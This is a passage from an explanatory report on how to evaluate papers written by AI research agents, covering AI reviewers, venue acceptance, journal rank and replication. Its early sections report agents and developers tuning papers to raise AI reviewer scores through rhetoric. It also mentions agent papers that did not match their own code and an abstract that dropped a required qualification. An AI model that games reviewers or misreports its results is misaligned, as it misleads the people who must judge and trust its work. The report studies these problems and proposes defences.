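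Evidence from real conferences points to an explanation other than favouritism towards AI-assisted papers. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews, using word patterns to detect AI assistance. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews gave AI-assisted papers scores 0.63 points higher than human reviews did, and other papers scores 0.25 points higher. When the two kinds of review were compared on the same paper, the gaps were 0.34 and 0.24, and the difference between them was not quite statistically significant. Among papers of similar quality, the gaps did not differ significantly.

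Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers, whether or not AI helped write them, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak. When they had GPT-4o write complete reviews, it gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. A developer would benefit from this leniency even though it isn't specific to AI papers, because a weak AI paper would still get a generous score. But the study covers mostly human research with some AI-assisted writing, so it doesn't settle how reviewers treat papers written entirely by agents.

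Wording affects AI reviewers' scores, whoever wrote the paper. *Style over Substance?* reports that nearly all of its six AI reviewers scored confident versions of a paper higher than hedged ones. Baumann and colleagues found that a single automated rewrite raised average scores from all three reviewing models they tested. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a less uniform effect in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*. They rewrote 120 ICLR submissions into 4,200 versions, changing the rhetoric but keeping the scientific content. Low scores tended to rise and high ones to fall, and repeated rewriting had diminishing returns. AI reviewers have also approved deliberately unsound papers. Ananya (2026) covers the wider problem for Science News in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

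### Defences

The simplest defence is to report a held-out score after every round of revision and stop revising when that score no longer improves. By that rule, ScientistTwo would have stopped after one round. The held-out reviewer should differ from the in-loop one as much as possible. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that a reviewing agent usually comes from the same model family as the writer, so the two can share weaknesses.

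A reviewer also stops being held out once its verdicts influence the work. The Stanford tool was held out for ScientistTwo, but the agents in the shadow evaluations consulted it while revising. Developers also tune to a held-out reviewer when they try several versions of an agent and release the one it scores highest. The Stanford tool's favourable verdicts on about half of ICLR's rejected papers suggest that even an independent reviewer can fail to tell strong papers from weak ones.

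Human spot checks guard against preferences that AI reviewers share. A fairly small sample can reveal a badly inflated acceptance rate. If experts would accept 92% of an agent's papers, the chance that they would accept 14 or fewer of a random 20 is less than 1%. In the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, experts rejected both papers by agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, which also does most of ScientistTwo's coding. Those agents had to design their own studies from a bare question, so the rejections don't contradict ScientistTwo's better ratings, but they show why its results may not hold for more open-ended work.

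Artifact checks make it harder to raise a score with invented results, but they still allow misleading interpretation. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the in-loop reviewer re-ran the code for all five first drafts and reproduced every reported number. Its main criticisms were about how the drafts interpreted those numbers. In one draft, control tests with scrambled data produced changes as large as those from the real data, yet the abstract presented the effect without the qualification that the agent's plan required. The agent fully adopted 29 of the reviewer's 40 criticisms and partly adopted the other 11, but the in-loop reviewer did not check the final versions.

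## Does the venue that accepts a paper show how good the research is?

A research agent can ask an AI reviewer for a new score as often as it likes, so it can easily tune a paper to the score. A real venue gives one verdict, often after months, so acceptance looks like a safer measure. How useful it is depends on how closely acceptance tracks quality in human research, and on whether the same relationship holds for papers written by AI systems.

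The usual argument for trusting venues is that experts read the submissions and choose the best. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Versus Better* that authors also tend to submit work they believe in, because a paper can spend months under review before being rejected. Acceptance therefore reflects the author's judgement as well as the referees'.

Some universities take the venue as a sign of research quality. *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* looked at how institutions' policies treat a journal's impact factor, roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. Only a minority of the institutions mentioned it, but 63% of those that did associated it with quality.

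### Do experts choose the better papers?

Referees' opinions help predict how influential a paper will be. In *What Do Editors Maximize?*, Card and DellaVigna (2020) studied submissions to four leading economics journals. Papers with better referee recommendations later received more citations. Editors followed the recommendations closely.

However, when referees rated two papers equally, the one by the more widely published author tended to receive more citations. Either readers cite well-known authors too much, or referees hold them to a higher standard. Card and DellaVigna asked specialists how many citations each paper in a matched pair deserved, and found no sign that the well-known authors were cited too much. Referees therefore seem to demand more from established authors, so two papers accepted by the same journal may have had to meet different standards.

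*Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those that editors had sent to referees received more citations than those they had rejected without review. But the journals rejected the 14 papers that became the most cited, 12 of them without review. Such journals reject nearly everything, and even a lottery that accepted 10% of papers would reject all 14 about 23% of the time, though expert selection should do much better than a lottery.

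Reviewing the same paper again can reverse the decision, as the NeurIPS experiments showed. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, cite an older experiment in which researchers changed the authors' names on 12 published psychology articles and resubmitted them. Most were rejected, on the grounds of serious methodological errors.

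Peer review could also improve the papers it accepts, but it seems to have little effect on their main conclusions. *Think preprints are unreliable?* (2026) reports on an analysis of biomedical preprints, which are papers posted online before review. Their main conclusions rarely changed after journal review. Most of the conclusions may have been sound to begin with, or referees may rarely catch the unsound ones.

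### Journal rank and influence

Brembs (2018) reports in *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* that journal rank explains about 20% of the variation in how often papers are cited. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45, and most of the variation is among papers in journals of the same rank. Suppose rank and citations both follow a bell curve on a suitable scale. If two papers appear in journals one standard deviation apart in rank, the paper in the higher-ranked journal will receive more citations about 64% of the time.

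Even this overstates what referees can detect, because papers in famous journals get more readers and therefore more citations. Citations also depend on things unrelated to quality. Dougherty and Horne list title length, the size of the author's social network and whether the topic is fashionable.

Careers in economics can depend heavily on publication venue, even though it is an imperfect signal of quality. Heckman and Moktan (2020), in *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, examined the careers of economists hired by 35 leading American departments. Publishing in the top five journals strongly influenced who received tenure. But a substantial share of influential papers appeared elsewhere, so an evaluator who counted only top-five acceptances would miss them.

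### Journal rank and reliability

If selective journals chose sounder research, their papers should contain fewer errors and use stronger methods. Brembs reviewed studies from several fields that tested whether they do.

| Field | What the studies measured | Result in higher-ranked journals |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine | Duplicated images | Fewer |
| Crystallography | Accuracy of molecular models | Below average in five leading journals |
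| Psychiatric genetics | Effect and sample sizes in 81 studies | More exaggerated effects, smaller samples |
| Neuroscience | Statistical power in 650 studies | No difference |
| Cognitive neuroscience and psychology | Statistical power | Lower |
| Animal studies of disease | Reported safeguards against bias in 2,671 papers | Randomisation reported less often, blinding equally often |
| Genomics | Gene names corrupted by spreadsheet software | More errors |
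| Medicine | Criteria for evidence-based medicine | Better in two studies, no difference in two |

Some of the results suggesting that prestigious journals publish less reliable research have fairly innocent explanations. Leading genomics journals may publish more corrupted gene names because they publish longer lists of genes, and some studies may have used randomisation without reporting it. Brembs's most cautious conclusion is that reliability does not depend on the venue, and the evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that prestigious journals are worse.

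Other studies have mostly had similar results. Dougherty and Horne analysed 45,144 psychology and neuroscience articles with software that recalculates statistical results from the numbers printed in a paper, and also examined 190 attempts to replicate earlier findings. A journal's impact factor was a weak and inconsistent predictor of accurate reporting, strong evidence and successful replication, and the relationship was sometimes negative. However, they used each journal's 2017 impact factor even for articles from the 1980s, which could hide a relationship that existed at the time.

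*Effect size and statistical power in the rodent fear conditioning literature* found a weak positive correlation (0.22) between its quality score and journal impact factor, but this was not statistically significant after correction for the number of relationships tested.

*Excess Success for Psychology Articles in the Journal Science* examined 18 articles from one of the most prestigious journals. In 15 of them, experiments succeeded more often than was plausible given their estimated statistical power. Authors can produce this pattern by leaving out failed experiments or trying several analyses, and a referee who sees only the finished manuscript would have trouble detecting it.

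Replication is a more direct test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) covers 164 papers from 54 well-known journals. About half of the papers (49.3%) replicated, meaning that a new study found a statistically significant result in the same direction. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. In sports and exercise science, *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* reports that only 28% of studies replicated. These studies came from journals in the top quarter of the field's ranking, according to *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science*.

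A failed replication does not prove that the original finding was false. The larger project's success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions of success. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) conclude that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to show whether a finding is true. But the results still make it hard to believe that acceptance by a good journal makes a finding dependable.

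### The case for using venues anyway

Journal rank may still be useful for judging many papers at once. Gong and colleagues argue that individual referees are noisy, but that a field's journal hierarchy combines thousands of their judgements over decades. Because random errors partly cancel across many papers, fifty acceptances from fifty submissions would be strong evidence about a research agent. Only a few referees read any single paper, so their errors do not cancel in the same way. Gong and colleagues treat a journal's tier as a proxy for how a field evaluates work, not for the work's true quality.

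Judging a paper by its venue also takes little time or expertise. A hiring committee with hundreds of applicants cannot read all their papers, and specialists who could judge the work are scarce. Someone comparing research agents has the same problem.

In 2012, a group of journal editors and publishers drafted the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which recommends that institutions not use impact factors or other journal-based measures in place of judging individual articles, or in decisions on hiring, promotion and funding. Dougherty and Horne report that hundreds of organisations have endorsed it.

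DORA's position fits the evidence on individual papers. If journal rank explains only a fifth of the variation in citations and almost none of the variation in reliability, assigning a journal's reputation to each of its articles will often be wrong. But the declaration doesn't make reading papers carefully any less work, which is probably why people still judge papers by the journals that publish them.

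### When polish becomes cheap

The evidence so far concerns papers written by people. Polishing a paper used to take them a lot of work, because it meant good prose, a thorough literature review, tidy figures, extra experiments and many robustness checks. Researchers who did that work had usually been careful with the research too, so a busy referee could reasonably treat polish as a sign of good research.

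Suppose 30% of submissions contain good research, and that 80% of the good papers and 30% of the weak ones are polished. A polished paper then has a 53% chance of being good. If research agents can polish every paper, that chance falls to 30%. A referee who still treats polish as a sign of quality will accept too many weak papers, even if doing so worked well before.

In Project APE, a test of research agents, the AI papers came close to published ones on robustness checks but were far behind on ideas. In ResearchArena, another such test, Claude Code's papers scored about as well as human conference submissions when judged on the manuscript alone, but nearly a third did not match their own code or data.

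Easily produced polish does more damage when referees rely heavily on it. If they mostly judge the question, the design and the evidence, polish will rarely change their decisions.

### What happened at a management journal

Gartenberg and colleagues tested part of this argument at *Organization Science*, a leading management journal they help edit. They analysed 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026, using Pangram's detection software to estimate how much of each abstract was AI-generated. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, those with heavy AI use in the abstract usually had heavy use throughout.

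The figures below cover submissions after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Readability is in standard deviations from the average, so a negative number means the text was harder to read than average.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Rejected without review | Invited to revise | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% | 0.04 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% | −0.33 |
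| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% | −0.61 |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% | −1.27 |

Papers with mostly AI-generated abstracts were about a quarter as likely to receive an invitation to revise as those with little or no AI text. Judging by the counts, about 10% of the first group were still awaiting a decision, compared with 4% of the second. Leaving these papers out changes the invitation rates only slightly, to 3.5% and 12.4%.

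AI-heavy papers had longer words, more jargon and more abstract nouns, so they were not more polished in the usual sense. But they also hedged less, used the passive voice less and gave more specific details. The readability formula depends on the length of words and sentences, so it can't measure whether the grammar is correct or the argument is easy to follow.

The prose seems to have mattered little to the editors. Among otherwise similar submissions, the rate of rejection without review was only 2.3 percentage points lower for those that were one standard deviation more readable. The difference in readability between the top and bottom rows of the table would therefore account for about 3 points of the 26-point gap in that rate. The editors were apparently responding to something else in the papers, and they probably did not know which ones AI had written.

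The link between the amount of AI text in a paper and the decision on it may have more to do with the authors than with AI. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors, the amount of AI text no longer had a significant effect on the decision. They suggest that authors with weak manuscripts may turn to AI as a last resort, or that authors may accept the AI's output without thinking it through.

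These results are reassuring about human editors, but they do not show how editors would treat papers by the best research agents. People presumably did the research behind most of these papers, even where AI wrote the text. Cohen adds in *AI is flooding peer review, and editors say it’s making science harder* that much of the text probably came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models write better and can also supply the experiments and checks referees expect.

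A rejected paper can also be submitted elsewhere. Gartenberg and colleagues searched for papers that their journal had rejected and found that other journals had published 1.9% of those with the most AI text, compared with 0.8% of those with little or no AI text. The 1.9% is only about eight papers, none of them in a selective journal, and many rejected papers were probably still under review. But "published in a peer-reviewed journal" can mean very little unless one knows which journal.

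### The same acceptance can mean different things

If a smaller share of AI-written papers than human papers are good, an accepted AI-written paper is less likely to be good than an accepted human one, even if referees judge both in the same way. With the error rates of the 2021 NeurIPS committees, an accepted paper has a 57% chance of meriting acceptance if 32% of all submissions do.

Now suppose that only 5% of an agent's papers merit acceptance. With the same referees, an accepted paper from the agent has a 13% chance of meriting acceptance. If the agent's weak papers are so poor that referees accept only 5% of them, the chance rises to 34%, still well below the figure for ordinary submissions. In both cases, acceptance is less informative because the agent submits so many weak papers for each good one, not because the venue has lowered its standards.

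Writing a paper used to take months, which limited this problem because few people would spend that time on work they thought was poor. An agent that writes a paper for $15 removes most of that restraint, and academic careers can reward people for using one. Gartenberg and colleagues identified business schools that had published more in a well-known set of leading journals after rankings based on those journals began in 2005. After ChatGPT's release, these schools increased their submissions more than similar schools that had not responded to the rankings. The extra papers contained noticeable amounts of AI text.

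### Standards move as submissions grow

Submissions to *Organization Science* rose 42% between 2022–23 and 2024–25, and those to NeurIPS rose 75% between 2023 and 2025. The 2026 AAAI conference received nearly 29,000 papers, about twice as many as the year before, according to Verma.

Such growth changes what an acceptance rate means. Suppose a conference accepts 2,500 of 10,000 papers, and the next year receives 7,500 more, all of them weak. If it still accepts 2,500, its acceptance rate drops from 25% to 14% and it looks more selective, although its standard hasn't changed. If it keeps the 25% rate, it must accept nearly 1,900 papers that it would previously have rejected. When a developer reports that an agent's paper got into a venue with a 14% acceptance rate, the low rate may reflect either a high standard or a large number of weak submissions.

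More submissions also need more referees. AAAI tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people in a year, so the committee probably includes many people with little experience. Screening at *Organization Science* has held up so far, but the journal had to expand from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60.

More than 30% of reviews at *Organization Science* now contain some AI-generated text. AI-heavy reviews paid more attention to theory and less to data than other reviews of the same paper. Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign that AI-heavy reviews affected the final decisions, which suggests that editors relied on their own judgement or on the other referees. Decisions could become noisier if editors have fewer useful reviews to rely on, even if the number of referees stays the same.

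### Fields differ, and some good work has no venue

Most of the evidence on journal rank and reliability comes from biology, medicine and psychology, while research agents have mostly written papers in machine learning and economics. Rank and reliability could be more closely related in those two fields. Machine-learning researchers can often rerun each other's code, and the American Economic Review has a data editor who checks accepted papers. In mathematics, a careful referee can check the whole argument by reading the paper. Acceptance may therefore not be equally good evidence of reliability in all of these fields.

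Venues also publish few negative results, even though these can be useful. The 2026 replication project examined every claim in 200 papers and estimated that 89.6% of 3,066 claims were statistically significant. Experiments fail far more often than the remaining 10.4% would suggest, so many failures must go unpublished. An agent that carefully showed that a promising idea does not work would save other researchers time, but it might struggle to get the result accepted outside a workshop for negative results.

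Journals and universities also give little credit for replicating someone else's study, and companies may never publish their most valuable engineering. A laboratory whose agents made training much cheaper would have good reason to keep the method secret, so the agents' most important work would not appear in any count of accepted papers.

### Measures that bypass the venue

Some measures of AI research don't depend on a venue. The clearest is a computer-checked proof, such as the Lean solutions that Adamczewski and Bloom required for their Erdős problems. Once a computer has verified every step, a journal's decision can add little confidence that the theorem is true.

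A proof checker such as Lean can establish that a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem is important or trivial. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, and a very long proof may not help them understand why the result holds. Proof checking also has no direct equivalent for a claim about how people respond to a minimum wage.

Another approach is to measure how often agents succeed at tasks that researchers need done. This measures usefulness inside a laboratory more directly than publication does, and it includes work that no journal would publish. But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can rise either because agents improve or because researchers learn which tasks to give them. Someone has also already decided that each task is worth doing, so a high success rate doesn't show that an agent can choose a good research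 question.

A test could cover more of a researcher's judgement by giving an AI model and a human expert the same open-ended tasks. Each would design experiments and draw conclusions, while one coding agent ran the experiments for both. This would separate the choice of experiments from the ability to program them. But if the organisers set the tasks, the test wouldn't cover how well the model chooses a problem to investigate. It also wouldn't require the model to produce a new finding or convince other researchers that the finding matters.

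### The QED score and its critics

The company QED Science is trying to replace journal rank with an AI score for each paper. It scored 57,455 biology preprints for originality and validity after removing the authors' names and institutions, and published a list of the top 574 as "The 1%" (QED Science, 2026). The company says the score depends more on a paper's claims and evidence than on its writing style.

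To test the score, QED Science gave experts 100 papers on which the score disagreed with the rank of the journal that eventually published them. *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the experts reached a confident judgement on 70 of the papers and agreed with the score on more than 64% of those. The company's announcement puts the figure at 75% of "decisive cases". With 70 papers, a rate of 64% has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 75%, so the score probably does match expert judgement better than journal rank when the two disagree. But the company ran the test itself, and journal rank is an easy baseline to beat.

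QED Science also reports that 12.9% of the papers it scored highly were published in lower-ranked journals, and treats this as evidence against using journal rank to measure research quality. This argument is circular because it assumes that those papers' scores were accurate.

In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Blekhman counted the authors' institutions and found Harvard, Stanford and MIT among those at the top. He suspects that the system learned the preferences of experts from such places. Oded Rechavi, who co-founded QED Science, replies that these institutions have more money and more established researchers, and so are likely to do better research. The list alone isn't enough to tell who is right, because nobody knows how many papers from each institution an unbiased ranking would include.

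Sina Booeshaghi, another critic quoted by Spichak, found the score's correlation with where papers were published "inconsistent and noisy" and objected that QED Science has not released its code. Booeshaghi also ran the company's white paper on the score through the company's tool, which gave it 46 out of 100.

For AI-written papers, the score has the same weaknesses as other AI reviewers that read only the manuscript. Developers who could freely obtain scores could also tune their agents to raise them.

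Blekhman's broader objection applies to every early measure, including acceptance by a venue. Researchers often have to test a finding, argue about it and build on it for a decade or more before they know how important it is. Research agents have been writing complete papers only since 2024, so nobody can yet judge their work that way.
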